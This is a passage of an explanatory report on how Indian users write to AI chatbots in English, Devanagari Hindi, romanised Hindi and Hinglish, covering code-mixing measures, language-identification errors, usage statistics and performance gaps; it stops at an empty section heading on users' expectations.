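# English, Hindi and Hinglish prompts to AI chatbots: what people type and how well models answer

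## Hinglish, code-mixing and the performance gap

Hinglish, a blend of Hindi and English, is common in urban India, and people mostly type it in Latin letters. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini accept it, along with English and Hindi in its official script, Devanagari. Someone who knows both languages can therefore write the same request in several ways, but the answers may not be equally good. The performance gap is the difference between a model's score on a request in English and its score on the same request in another form. Interpreting the gap requires knowing how that form differs from English.

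*The "higher" status language does not always win* (2020), a paper on the competition between Hindi and English in India, treats "Hinglish" as an umbrella term. It covers everything from single borrowed words to switching so dense that people who know only Hindi or only English cannot follow it.

### One request, four ways

*Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on mixed Indian-language instructions, gives "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" as an example of how a Hindi–English speaker might ask about a loan. The same request can take at least four forms.

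| Form | The request | Letters | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | What do I have to do to get this loan? | Latin | English |
| Hindi in Devanagari | इस कर्ज़ के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? | Devanagari | Hindi |
| Romanised Hindi | Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? | Latin | Hindi |
| Hinglish | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? | Latin | Hindi, with one English noun |

The Devanagari and romanised versions sound identical when someone reads them aloud. Only the letters differ. From romanised Hindi to Hinglish the letters stay the same and the vocabulary changes: the English *loan* takes the place of *karz*. (The Hinglish version also has *yeh* where textbook grammar wants *is*, which is a matter of casual style and has nothing to do with English.)

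Writing Hindi in Latin letters is different from mixing English words into it, though a reader who doesn't know Hindi may see Latin letters in both cases and take both for a sort of English. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of *aap kaise hain*, "how are you", which is written in Latin letters but is entirely Hindi in vocabulary, grammar and register. The paper also cites a collection of WhatsApp messages from patients in which 83% of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. This figure doesn't measure how much English the patients used. A writer can also mix English into Hindi without using any Latin letters, for example by spelling *loan* in Devanagari as लोन.

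When asked for romanised text, a language model can get the language right but the script wrong, or the reverse. Sharma and colleagues had four models rewrite 142 English question-and-answer pairs in romanised Hindi, Telugu and Kannada. In Telugu, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash put native script into 24 of the 142 answers, and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B returned the English original word for word in 16. Qwen's English copies scored a perfect 1.0 on an automatic similarity measure, while its genuine romanised Telugu averaged 0.67. A test that does not check script and language separately can therefore rank untranslated English above romanised Telugu.

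### Mixing, switching and the matrix language

Linguists tend to distinguish mainly between language changes within a sentence and changes between sentences. Das and Gambäck (2014), in *Identifying Languages at the Word Level in Code-Mixed Indian Social Media Text*, call the first "code-mixing" and keep "code-switching" mainly for the second. Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, make the same distinction but note that people often use the terms interchangeably. Others use "code-switching" for both.

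Code-mixing here means using words or grammar from two languages within one sentence or message, as when a person types the loan request in Hinglish. Language switching means changing language between messages or turns, as when a person asks in Hindi, dislikes the answer and asks again in English. For chatbots, the message is a more useful unit than the sentence because the model receives the message whole. *Challenges and Limitations with the Metrics Measuring the Complexity of Code-Mixed Text* (Srivastava and Singh, 2021) gives the example "kal me movie dekhne ja raha hu. How are the reviews?" ("I'm going to see a movie tomorrow. How are the reviews?"). As a single message it counts as code-mixing, although a strict linguist would find both mixing and switching in it.

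Hindi and English can also mix within a single word. In one collection of Hindi–English Facebook posts, Das and Gambäck attributed about 55% of the language switching to changes within sentences, 37% to whole sentences in the other language, and 8% to single words that join a stem from one language to an ending from the other.

The matrix language of a mixed sentence is the one that supplies its grammar. In the loan request, it is Hindi. *Ke liye* ("for") follows its noun, the verb comes last, and English supplies one noun, used where *karz* would go.

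Other sentences are harder to analyse. One example, from an article in The Conversation by a linguist who studies Hinglish, is "She was bhunno-ing the masala-s jub phone ki ghuntee bugee", which means "she was frying the spices when the phone rang". The first half is English grammar with a Hindi verb stem in it, and the second half is Hindi grammar around the word *phone*. The theory behind the term "matrix language" handles this by assigning a matrix language to each clause separately. *A Survey of Code-switching* (Doğruöz, Bullock and colleagues, 2023) reports deeper objections, namely that the criteria are ambiguous and that different ways of finding the matrix language reliably agree only on simple insertions. The loan request is a simple insertion, so these objections don't affect it, but much real Hinglish is more complicated.

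### Why romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling

Romanised text is text in a language such as Hindi written in Latin letters. Chinese has a standard system for this, pinyin, but Hindi has only formal schemes for scholars and no system that ordinary people share. Roark, Wolf-Sonkin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* that people write down roughly what they hear, and that spellings vary with regional pronunciation, habit and idiosyncrasy. They cite the comments under one blog post, where the Hindi word for corruption appears as *bhrastachar*, *bhrashtachar*, *barashtachaar* and *bharastachar*.

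Jain, Chauhan and colleagues (2020), who built the Hindi song lyric generator *Bollyrics*, found six places in the three-word sentence *ye jaruri hai* ("it is necessary") where a writer can choose between two spellings, such as *ye* or *yeh*, *j* or *z*, and *u* or *oo*. Those choices produce 2⁶, or 64, versions of the sentence. In the loan request, *padega* could also be spelled *parega*, because the Hindi consonant in the middle falls somewhere between an English *d* and an English *r*.

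For *Input Scheme for Hindi Using Phonetic Mapping* (2012), researchers gave 50 people the same three-page Hindi document and half an hour to romanise it, so that they wouldn't have long to think about the correct spelling. People spelled the same Hindi character in several ways, and used the same Latin spelling for several Hindi characters. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) lists further causes of spelling variation, including accents that drop the breathy consonants of Hindi and the clipped style left over from the length limits of early text messages.

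This creates two problems for software. A model's tokeniser, which cuts text into units, may cut each spelling differently, and the language becomes harder to recognise. Hindi and Urdu are easy to tell apart in Devanagari and Perso-Arabic script, but they look very much alike in Latin letters. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) worked on distinguishing 20 romanised Indian languages and raised the best reported score on a standard test from 74.7 to 88.2 out of 100, which still leaves many errors. Automated counts of languages in chat logs therefore contain errors of this kind.

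### Measuring the mix

The usual measure of how mixed a text is comes from Das and Gambäck. Their Code-Mixing Index, or CMI, is

CMI = 100 × (1 − words of the dominant language ÷ words that belong to some language)

Names, abbreviations and emoticons count as belonging to no language, so the index excludes them. If a text contains nothing else, its index is zero by definition.

Seven of the eight words in the loan request are Hindi and one, *loan*, is English, so its CMI is 100 × (1 − 7/8) = 12.5. The English, Devanagari and romanised Hindi versions all score 0 because each uses one language throughout. Script therefore doesn't affect the index, and a researcher who filters messages by CMI will discard pure romanised Hindi along with pure English.

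The highest possible CMI for two languages is 50, when each supplies half the words. One of the ten Hinglish datasets that Srivastava and Singh list has a reported CMI of 75.76. The standard formula cannot produce that number from Hindi and English alone, so the dataset's creators must have used a different calculation and called it CMI.

Mean CMI also depends on whether it includes single-language utterances. Das and Gambäck's English–Bengali chats had a mean CMI of 24.5 across utterances with some mixing, but 5.2 across all utterances, because nearly four in five used only one language.

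A more basic difficulty is deciding which language a word belongs to. *Main* means "I" in Hindi but is also an English adjective. *Loan* could be an English word in a Hindi sentence or a Hindi word borrowed from English. Doğruöz and colleagues say that a lone word rarely provides enough evidence to decide, and that linguists who look closely can analyse most such insertions as borrowings, often one-off ones. If an annotator labels *loan* as Hindi, the CMI of the request falls from 12.5 to 0. Human raters can also disagree about how mixed a sentence is. When Srivastava and Singh asked three bilingual annotators to rate the mixing in sample sentences from 0 to 10, one sentence with a CMI of 0 got ratings of 0, 1 and 9.

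The index also ignores word order. Srivastava and Singh swapped two words in a sentence meaning roughly "Father will stay in the hospital now". The new sentence placed the hospital inside Father, but its score was the same. CMI measures the proportions of each language in a sentence, so it can't show whether anyone would write that sentence.

### How Hinglish became common

India gives 22 languages official status in at least some regions and uses Hindi and English to communicate nationwide. English brings prestige and better jobs, but fluency takes years of rich exposure, which The Conversation article says is largely limited to the urban upper classes. Many more people pick up some English and mix it with their Hindi, which sounds modern but still local.

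Doğruöz and colleagues describe a study of seven Bollywood scripts from 1982 to 2004 that found a drift towards English. The early films are in Hindi with occasional English, while English dominates the later ones, especially among younger characters.

The Conversation article also reports an experiment in which researchers interviewed 24 people who claimed to be bilingual in Hindi and English, and asked them to speak only Hindi. Nobody managed it, and English made up 18.5% of what they said. The article draws on *What is India speaking?* (Parshad, Bhowmick and colleagues, 2016). An earlier version of the paper (Parshad, Chand and colleagues, 2014) describes the method and puts the average at 18.26%. All 24 were north Indians who had learned Hindi at home. The interviews lasted 5 to 15 minutes and covered childhood, family and cricket, subjects for which any native speaker has the Hindi words.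 The researchers left long-established loanwords, such as *police* and *telephone*, out of the count.

Interviews by Parshad and colleagues show that English words slip into educated Hindi speech even when people are trying to keep them out. The researchers also conclude that many supposed bilinguals belong to a separate class of Hinglish speakers who cannot speak pure Hindi at all, and that the Indian census therefore overcounts bilinguals. Those conclusions are too strong for the data. The number of English words per person ranged from 3 to 444, and the shortest interview contained 172 words, so the person who used the fewest English words spoke more than 98% Hindi and hardly lacks the ability to speak it.

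The habit is also far from universal. The same researchers examined television interviews with 189 rural Hindi speakers and found 80 English words in 68 minutes of speech, most of them old loans or terms for government and technology. All of this evidence comes from speech, and people may mix languages differently when they type to a chatbot.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language has little digital text or labelled data for training models, however many people speak it. The best-known attempt to classify languages by these resources is *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes. It counted labelled datasets in two large catalogues and used Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for unlabelled text.

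| Class | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (almost no data) | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Navajo |
| 2 | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Konkani |
| 3 | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
| 4 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch |
| 5 (most data) | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

The classes reflect how much data a language has, not how many people speak it. Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal with tens of millions of speakers, is in class 1 with Navajo, which has fewer than 200,000. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with Dutch and Somali, which they say have 29 million and 18 million native speakers. Dutch had about 2 million Wikipedia articles and 69 catalogued datasets, while Somali had 5,500 articles and two datasets.

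The scheme dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, and today's models are trained on far more than Wikipedia, so a language's class does not predict how well a current chatbot handles it. The classes are worth knowing mainly because researchers still use them to choose and group languages.

Hindi falls in the top two classes, but that describes Hindi written in Devanagari, and the scheme does not classify Hinglish. Roark and colleagues point out that much romanised writing in South Asian languages consists of private messages, which nobody can freely collect as training data. A language can therefore have plenty of available text in one script but little in another.

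### Two ways to state the gap

Das and colleagues define the performance gap as a model's accuracy in English minus its accuracy on the mixed version. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 68.7% in English to 61.2% on the most heavily mixed prompts in their test, a gap of 7.5 percentage points. Sarvam-30B, an Indian model with dedicated training on Indian languages, fell from 64.2% to 56.1%, a gap of 8.1 points. If the gap is instead measured as a ratio, dividing the mixed score by the English one, Claude kept 89% of its English accuracy and Sarvam 87%.

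Both measures put Claude slightly ahead here, but they can disagree. Suppose one model falls from 90% to 80% and another from 30% to 21%. The first loses more points, 10 against 9, but keeps 89% of its English score, while the second keeps only 70%. The stronger model's errors also double, from 10 in 100 to 20, while the weaker model's rise only from 70 to 79. Claude and Sarvam show a slight reversal of this kind, with errors up 24% for Claude and 23% for Sarvam. No single measure is correct. Someone who relies on a strong model will care about the doubled errors, and someone choosing between models needs the raw scores, because a small gap may only mean that the model was already poor in English.

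Which two forms a study compares also matters. English and Devanagari Hindi differ in vocabulary, grammar and script. Devanagari and romanised Hindi differ only in script and in the inconsistent spelling that comes with romanisation. Romanised Hindi and Hinglish differ mainly in vocabulary. A study that compares English directly with Hinglish may well find a gap, but it cannot show whether the Hindi, the spelling or the mixing caused it.

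## Which languages people type to chatbots

How much a performance gap matters depends on how many people write in each form. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) provides the broadest count. It reports that more than half of ChatGPT's active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic. Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have had the largest percentage increases in their share of users since July 2023. A language can grow that quickly and still be rare if its initial share was tiny, but each of these three had at least a million active users by June 2026.

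The figures cover adults with individual accounts, free or paid, who sent a message in the week before the month began.

### One language per user

OpenAI assigns each user one primary language, the one they use in the most messages. Someone who writes 51 messages in English and 49 in Hindi counts as an English user, and the figures don't reflect the Hindi messages. Someone who writes 40 in English, 35 in Hindi and 25 in Marathi also counts as an English user, though most of their messages are in other languages.

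The share of users who write mainly in a language can therefore be very different from the share of messages in that language. Suppose half of users write mainly in a language other than English, everyone sends the same number of messages, and nobody uses more than two languages. If the mainly English users write only in English, and the others write just over half their messages in their main language and the rest in English, about 25% of messages are in other languages. If the mainly English users instead write just over half their messages in English and the rest in another language, and the others never use English, the figure is about 75%.

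*Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a small study of switching among four languages, found that 28% to 67% of participants switched at least once in a chat, depending on the chatbot and the topic.

Code-mixing is another problem for the rule, because OpenAI mentions no category for mixed messages. It is unclear whether the Hinglish loan request would count as Hindi, English or something else. Someone who writes only in Hinglish would still be assigned a single language.

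### The missing Hindi figure

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India, roughly one in eight of its 800 million or more worldwide. India was still the company's second-largest market in late June (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI hires Uber India's chief as its first managing director*). By November, it had overtaken the United States to rank first in weekly users, and its user base had doubled since January, according to OpenAI's India head (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users*). Even so, Hindi is not among the three leading languages after English.

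One possible reason Hindi trails Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic is that Indians mostly write to ChatGPT in English. But Hindi is the first language of fewer than half of Indians, while the other three each draw users from many countries, so Hindi could trail them even if every Hindi speaker wrote in Hindi. OpenAI's software may also count a good deal of Hindi as another language. All three explanations could be true, and the ranking alone can't show how much each contributes.

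OpenAI's main publications on usage don't give the share of Indian use that is in Hindi or Hinglish. *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) divides Indian messages by topic, work or private use, age and type of first name. Users aged 18 to 24 send just under half of these messages, compared with about a third worldwide. *From asking to doing* (2026), which introduced country-by-country data in August, compares countries by amount of use, topic and age. The online charts in *Signals individual data* (2026), which OpenAI updated in October, have no breakdown by language either.

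### 238 prompts from India

Khona (2025) collected 238 prompts from 40 people in India for *Behind India's ChatGPT Conversations*. All were in English or Hinglish, and nobody submitted a prompt in Hindi alone or in any other Indian language.

Khona circulated an anonymous online form through LinkedIn and WhatsApp in August 2025. It asked people to paste in their last five ChatGPT prompts unedited, including typos. This is better than asking people which language they use, because they may misremember or give the answer they think sounds right. The typos suggest that many participants followed this instruction. For example, one person with a sore throat had told ChatGPT about a "sour through". Participants could still leave out prompts they found embarrassing. The total is also higher than the 200 prompts that 40 people would have sent at five each, so some people must have sent more than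 five or Khona must have split some entries.

The 40 participants lived in at least 15 cities, with eight each in Mumbai and Bangalore and six in Delhi. Twenty-three were between 26 and 35 years old, and 34 used ChatGPT every day. Their prompts averaged about 1,080 characters, several times the length of the loan request.

The most serious limitation for studying Hinglish is that Khona does not separate it from English. The result would be the same whether one or 237 of the 238 prompts were in Hinglish. The paper's discussion refers to the dominance of English, and the Hindi it cites consists of single terms such as *gaj* (a yard, as a measure) and *sendha namak* (rock salt). Indians use such words in otherwise ordinary English, so we can't infer from them how often people typed something like the Hinglish loan request. Without separate counts, we also can't tell how many of these users might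 encounter a performance gap.

The sample cannot represent India either. LinkedIn is a network for professionals, and a form shared on WhatsApp tends to reach people similar to those who share it. The instructions that Khona reproduces are in English, so a person who reads only Hindi or Tamil was unlikely to answer them. The way Khona found participants therefore partly explains why the sample has no prompts in Hindi alone. Khona acknowledges this and warns that the sample probably excludes rural users, people who don't speak English and people on lower incomes.

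Business Today (2026) reports, using OpenAI data, that nearly half of India's AI users live in ten cities, so the urban bias matters less for claims about current users than for claims about the whole population. But many people in Mumbai are neither professionals nor comfortable in English.

Forty people is a small sample, even of English-speaking urban professionals. If Khona had drawn them at random from that group and none had used an Indian language on its own, the true share who do could still be as high as about 7%, at 95% confidence. Having 238 prompts doesn't narrow this much, because one person's prompts are likely to be in the same language.

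### Counting languages in chat logs

Outsiders can count the languages in public collections of chats. WildChat (2024) collected a million ChatGPT conversations by offering users free access. Khona points out that this may have attracted people looking for unrestricted content. A language count from WildChat would describe those users at that time, before much of ChatGPT's growth in India.

Researchers can't read a million conversations, so they count languages with a language identifier, a program that guesses the language of a text. Identifiers generally return one label for each text, but counting code-mixed messages requires a label for every word. *COMI-LINGUA* (2025), a large Hinglish dataset, has word-by-word language labels from three human annotators. It illustrates the difficulty of identifying languages with a sentence about having to get to the office tomorrow in bad traffic.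 The first half, "Kal mujhe ऑफिस जाना hai", is Hindi in a mix of Latin and Devanagari letters, with the English word *office* in Devanagari. The second half is English in Latin letters, except for *traffic*, which is also in Devanagari.

### How an identifier gets romanised Hindi wrong

Most fast language identifiers work from spelling. They cut a text into short runs of letters, score each language on a fixed list by comparing these with its typical runs, and choose the language with the highest score. If that score is too low, the program may report the language as unknown, or the researcher may discard the text.

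Hindi in Devanagari is easy to tell from English because the two share no letters. The romanised loan request, "Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?", is much harder. To identify it correctly, a language identifier needs a label for Hindi in Latin letters, and many have had none. *Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) considered four public identifiers, of which only Google's CLD3 had one. A program without that label has to classify the request as English or another language it covers in Latin letters, or return no answer.

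An identifier with such a label is most likely to confuse romanised Hindi with related languages. An Urdu speaker could type the romanised loan request word for word, so even a perfect identifier could not tell from the text alone whether it was Hindi or Urdu. Romanised Hindi can also be confused with English. *PHINC* (2020), a collection of Hinglish social media posts with English translations, lists *is*, *me* and *to* as words that could belong to either language. In romanised Hindi they can mean "this", "in" and "then", and the loan request begins with one of them. The Hinglish version adds *loan*, which is further evidence for English.

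Madhani and colleagues built a language identifier called IndicLID to handle romanised text. It first checks whether more than half of the characters are Latin. If so, a fast program scores the romanised languages, and IndicLID accepts the result if its confidence is above 60%. Otherwise, it passes the text to a slower and usually more accurate language model. The *COMI-LINGUA* sentence is about two-thirds Latin by letter count, so IndicLID would treat all of it as romanised text and give it one label.

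The fast program alone was right 98.6% of the time on text in native scripts. The full system was right 80.4% of the time on romanised text in 20 Indian languages, and Hindi was among its worst languages. It recognised only 53% of romanised Hindi sentences, compared with 93% for Tamil, and confused Hindi mainly with Maithili, Urdu and Punjabi. It did worst on texts of fewer than ten words, and the loan request has eight.

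Much of the trouble came from the training data. Madhani and colleagues had little romanised text written by people, so they produced it by machine, which gave each Hindi word the same spelling every time. IndicLID scored 96% when they tested it on machine-romanised sentences too. Benton and colleagues, at Google, varied the spellings in the training data to imitate the way people vary them. This and some romanised text from the web raised accuracy on the 20-language test to 92%.

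The table shows the results for Hindi alone. The last column, recall divided by precision, is the number of sentences an identifier labeled Hindi, correctly or not, for every 100 sentences in Hindi.

| Identifier | Languages in test | Romanised Hindi recognised as Hindi | Labelled Hindi per 100 actual Hindi sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madhani and colleagues, fast program only | 20 | 16% | 24 |
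| Madhani and colleagues, slow model only | 20 | 60% | 79 |
| Madhani and colleagues, full system | 20 | 53% | 69 |
| Benton and colleagues, uniform spellings | 11 | 60% | 83 |
| Benton and colleagues, varied spellings | 11 | 86% | 106 |

The 11-language test is easier because it leaves out some of Hindi's close relatives, including Maithili, so comparing the 53% with the 86% doesn't fairly measure progress. The slow model alone also does better on Hindi than the full system, because the fast program sometimes gives wrong answers with high confidence.

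Real chats are probably harder than either test. The Hindi sentences came from Wikipedia, and people then romanised them. Madhani and colleagues also removed nearly 8% of them, mostly short ones that were made up of names or English loanwords or that annotators couldn't assign to a language. Chat messages contain plenty of text like that. But the programs tested are small and built for speed, and a large language model may do better. Benton and colleagues did not test ChatGPT or Gemini, and they consider such models too expensive for sorting text at scale.

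Neither study reports how often romanised Hindi is labelled as English. Google's test could not have shown this because English was not on its list of languages. The nearest figures are from speech, where *Anuvani-LID* (2026), an identifier for spoken Indian languages, labelled 28% of Hinglish recordings as Urdu and 23% as English. These rates may not hold for typed Hinglish, since spelling plays no part in speech.

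### Which way the errors push the counts

Errors of this kind are more likely to make Hindi look rarer than it is. When an identifier mislabels a Hindi message as Urdu or Punjabi, the Hindi count falls but the total for languages other than English stays the same. When it mislabels the message as English, both fall. Considering labelling errors alone, OpenAI's "over half" and Hindi's place in the ranking are both more likely to be too low than too high.

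The last row of the table is an exception, because the Urdu, Punjabi and other sentences wrongly labelled Hindi outnumbered the Hindi sentences that the identifier missed. But that test had about as many sentences in each of Urdu and Punjabi as in Hindi. Indian chatbot users probably send more messages in Hindi than in either of those languages, so there would be fewer mislabelled messages to offset the missed Hindi ones.

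OpenAI's plurality rule corrects some of these errors and makes others worse. If a person writes only romanised Hindi and the identifier recognises 53% of it, Hindi is still the most common label and the rule gives the right answer. But if a person writes 36 messages in English and 64 in romanised Hindi, the identifier labels 36 messages as English and about 34 as Hindi, even if it never confuses the two. It scatters the remaining 30 over Urdu, Punjabi and other languages. The rule then counts the person as an English user, although nearly two-thirds of the messages were in Hindi. At a recognition rate of 86%, the same person would count as a Hindi user, and only people who wrote more than about 46% of their messages in English would count as English users. People who write in both languages are therefore most at risk of being misclassified.

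Pasted text also makes English look more common than it is in what people type themselves. If someone pastes in a long English email and adds a line of Hindi asking for a reply, the message is mostly English by letter count.

The direction of the error is less clear for Hinglish. When a language identifier labels a mixed message as either English or Hindi, it inflates the count for that language, and the counts don't show how many people mix the two.

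The size of these effects in OpenAI's figures is unknown, because the June publication doesn't describe the language identifier used. If OpenAI used one of its own large models, the errors could be much smaller than those in the table. Khona's 238 prompts are few enough for a person to read, so an identifier's mistakes need not affect the result, but recruiting participants through English-speaking professional networks favours English.

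## Why multilingual people write in English or a mix

Counts of prompts by language can't show why someone who speaks Hindi at home asks a chatbot about a loan in English or Hinglish. Researchers and users have suggested five main reasons. Several could apply to the same person, but they would lead that person to switch languages in different situations.

| Proposed reason | When a person should change language |
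|---|---|
| English gets better answers | After good answers in another language, or bad ones in English |
| The task is in English | When the subject is home or local life |
| The keyboard favours Latin letters | When dictating, or typing on a convenient Hindi keyboard |
| People expect a machine to know one language | When the chatbot itself uses another language or a mix |
| Habit or status | Rarely, if it is habit; in private, if it is status |

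Surveys and interviews record the reasons people give, which they may have thought of only when a researcher asked. Chat logs record what people type, but rarely why. Experiments can link a reason to what people type if researchers change one circumstance and the language people use changes with it.

### Better answers in English

Ivanova, Fedorova and colleagues (2025), in *Surveying Professional Writers on AI*, conclude that multilingual users prefer English because chatbots perform better in it. They surveyed 301 non-fiction writers, born in 49 countries, who took paid work through the crowdsourcing platform Toloka. Among those who used chatbots and knew a language besides English, nearly half used chatbots only in English. Most respondents agreed that answers were more accurate and relevant in English, while 22% reported similar performance in both their languages. On a scale where English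 scored 10, Spanish averaged 8.3, Hindi 7 and Yoruba 4. The Hindi ratings did not vary, so that figure may come from a single writer.

Other answers in the survey fit this conclusion less well. Of the writers who used only English, 60% had never tried a chatbot in another language. (The wording could also mean 60% of a smaller group, those who were sure that chatbots couldn't speak their language.) Those who had tried were generally satisfied. Some writers felt little need for another language. Some speakers of Swahili, Urdu, Turkish and Tagalog ticked "I'm sure AI chatbots can't speak my language", although ChatGPT supported all four. Beliefs about quality clearly matter, but many of these writers had formed them without trying a chatbot in another language.

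An older study, *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier* (Prather, Leinonen and colleagues, 2024), looked at people who did have experience of both. In early 2024, the researchers gave programming students in Saudi Arabia, New Zealand and Portugal examples of what a program should do. The students had to write a prompt in their native language that would make a language model produce working code. They could revise the prompt until the code passed a set of tests.

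Afterwards, many Arabic and Chinese speakers said their own language was more expressive, but they thought the model understood English more accurately. One Chinese speaker suggested this was partly because writing in English required organising the sentence and thinking about grammar, which was slower but left less out. The Portuguese speakers did not report this trade-off and mostly found the exercise easy.

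The students' prompts give a different picture from their comments.

| Students' language | Language of their course | Prompts in own language | Mixed or nearly all English | Own-language prompts that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Arabic | 1,123 | 25 | 5% |
| Chinese | English | 40 | 48 | 15% |
| Portuguese | Portuguese | 428 | 6 | 18% |

The language of the course predicts people's choice of language better than the quality of the answers does. The Chinese speakers, who were studying in English, used English or a mix in more than half of their prompts. Only about 2% of the Arabic speakers' prompts were mixed or nearly all English, even though their prompts failed far more often than the others' and they complained most about the model.

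This is weak evidence about which language people choose freely, because the instructions asked for their native language. Prather and colleagues also removed everyone who had prompted only in English, the people whose choices would be most informative. The Chinese speakers were postgraduates, who may have had better English than the undergraduates in the other two groups.

Bad answers in one language might also put people off the chatbot altogether. *Mind the Gap!* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 32 bilingual writers, who each wrote two charity advertisements with an AI assistant, one in English and one in Spanish. The assistant ran on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which followed instructions better in English. While writing the English advertisement, the half who had started in Spanish asked the assistant to draft text 10 times in total, compared with 28 times for the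 half who had started in English.

Biswas and colleagues infer that people judged the English assistant by their experience of the Spanish one. If so, a Hindi speaker who gets a poor answer in Hindi may use the chatbot less in every language, rather than just switching to English. But each group had only 16 writers, and those who began with Spanish used the drafting feature less in both languages, so they may have been less keen on it from the start.

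### When the task is already in English

The programming students gave another reason for using English, unrelated to how well the model understands. Programming keywords, documentation and tutorials are mostly in English, so students had learned to think about code in English. One Chinese speaker said that writing prompts in Chinese "felt like I was translating my own thoughts". The researchers allowed English terms such as *string*, *array* and *function* in the native-language category, so many of the prompts in the middle column of the table may have been mixed by the definition of code-mixing used here.

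Work also leads people to use English. More than 90% of the chatbot users whom Ivanova and colleagues surveyed used chatbots mainly in English, which was their main working language. They may have preferred English as much because their clients wanted it as because of the quality of the answers. But work probably doesn't explain all the English in Khona's sample of urban professionals, because only 17 of the 40 used ChatGPT primarily for work.

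People can also write prompts in another language for tasks that involve English. *OLA* (2026), a study of which language chatbots reply in, describes people who give an instruction in one language and the material in another. In its example, someone asks in Korean whether an AI wrote an English passage. An Indian applicant could similarly paste in an English job advertisement and ask in Hinglish for a covering letter.

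When the writers in the Toloka survey wanted text in a language other than English, about 70% wrote the prompt in that language. Another 20% wrote the prompt in English and then translated the result, so they must have had a reason for using English other than the language of the finished work.

### Topic against habit in Curaçao and Aruba

To tell whether topic or habit determines which language people use, researchers need to vary the topic while keeping the person and the chatbot the same. The four-language study, *Beyond Bilingual*, did this with 42 university students in Curaçao and Aruba, Caribbean islands where many people use Dutch, English, Spanish and a local creole (Papiamentu on Curaçao, Papiamento on Aruba).

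These students use different languages in different settings. Most said they mainly used Papiamentu/o with family (74%) and friends (83%), and Dutch at university (60%). With AI, 67% said they mainly used English, which was not the top answer for any of the other settings. A reason that applies equally to all conversations, such as being most fluent in English, can't explain this pattern.

Each student had two five-minute chats, the first about studies and career plans and the second about local food and customs. Eighteen students chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 24 with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. The researchers told the students they could write in any language and switch as they normally would. The chatbot opened both chats in English, then replied in whatever language the student had last used.

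English dominated both chats, but the students used more Papiamentu/o and Spanish in the second.

| Average share of a student's messages | University chat | Food and culture chat |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch or English, all 42 students | 78.1% | 67.4% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, all 42 students | 14.9% | 23.6% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, GPT-5.5 group | 2.8% | 22.4% |
| Papiamentu/o or Spanish, Llama group | 23.9% | 24.5% |

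Nearly all of the rise from 15% to 24% comes from the 18 students who used GPT-5.5. The change was statistically significant in that group but not across all 42 students (p = 0.08). The difference between the groups is weak evidence about the models, because students used whichever model was available on the day and the groups may have differed to begin with.

Even in the GPT-5.5 group, topic may not fully explain the difference. Every student discussed university first, so some may have used more Papiamentu/o in the second chat because they had learned the chatbot could understand it. The second chat also included a question about a popular local food. A student who answered with only the name of a dish may have been counted as writing in Papiamentu/o without really choosing the language.

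A comparison group of 20 international students at an English-language medical school in Curaçao, all of whom used GPT-5.5, showed a similar pattern to the GPT-5.5 group. English fell from 99% of their messages about university to 87% of those about food and culture, and Urdu and Punjabi were among the languages that replaced it. These students also had the chats in the same order.

The results suggest that students default to English and that some switch away from it for certain topics. Even on local food and customs, about two-thirds of messages were in Dutch or English. It is hard to say how much of this is habit, because the chatbot opened in English, which invited an English reply. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend varying the opening language.

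Students who rated themselves more familiar with AI switched languages less, by about 1.3 switches for each step on a five-point scale. Regular users may settle into English out of habit, or they may have learned that it works better. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covers only 35 students.

Multilingual people were using English on their devices before AI chatbots. *Translation of Bengali Terms in Mobile Phones* (2012) reports a survey in West Bengal, where people preferred Indian languages for conversation, newspapers and television but wanted their phones in English. Highly educated people were especially likely to use English. The author suspected that badly translated menus were a main cause. About 15% of the phones offered no other language, and about 20% of people didn't know whether theirs did. The habit of using English may therefore have begun as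 a sensible response to poor software. The survey had only a few factual questions, as its author admits, and none about why people chose English.

### Why the Caribbean result may not hold for Hinglish

Students in the *Beyond Bilingual* study mixed languages in only 13 of 479 messages (2.7%), and 12 of those paired English with another language. In the other, a student wrote in Papiamentu about a future teaching career but used Dutch for "policy/education inspection", much as the Hinglish loan request uses an English noun.

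Hindi speakers are likely to mix languages more than the Caribbean students, who reported using different languages in different settings. Hinglish speakers mix Hindi and English in everyday talk, and Parshad and colleagues found that they do so even when asked to speak only Hindi. All four Caribbean languages also use Latin letters, so the study can't show what happens when changing language might mean changing keyboard.

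The chatbot may also have discouraged mixing, because people tend to adapt to the way a chatbot writes. It was instructed to use only one language in each reply, so students probably saw little mixing, although at least one reply combined Dutch and Papiamentu.

### What people expect a chatbot to understand

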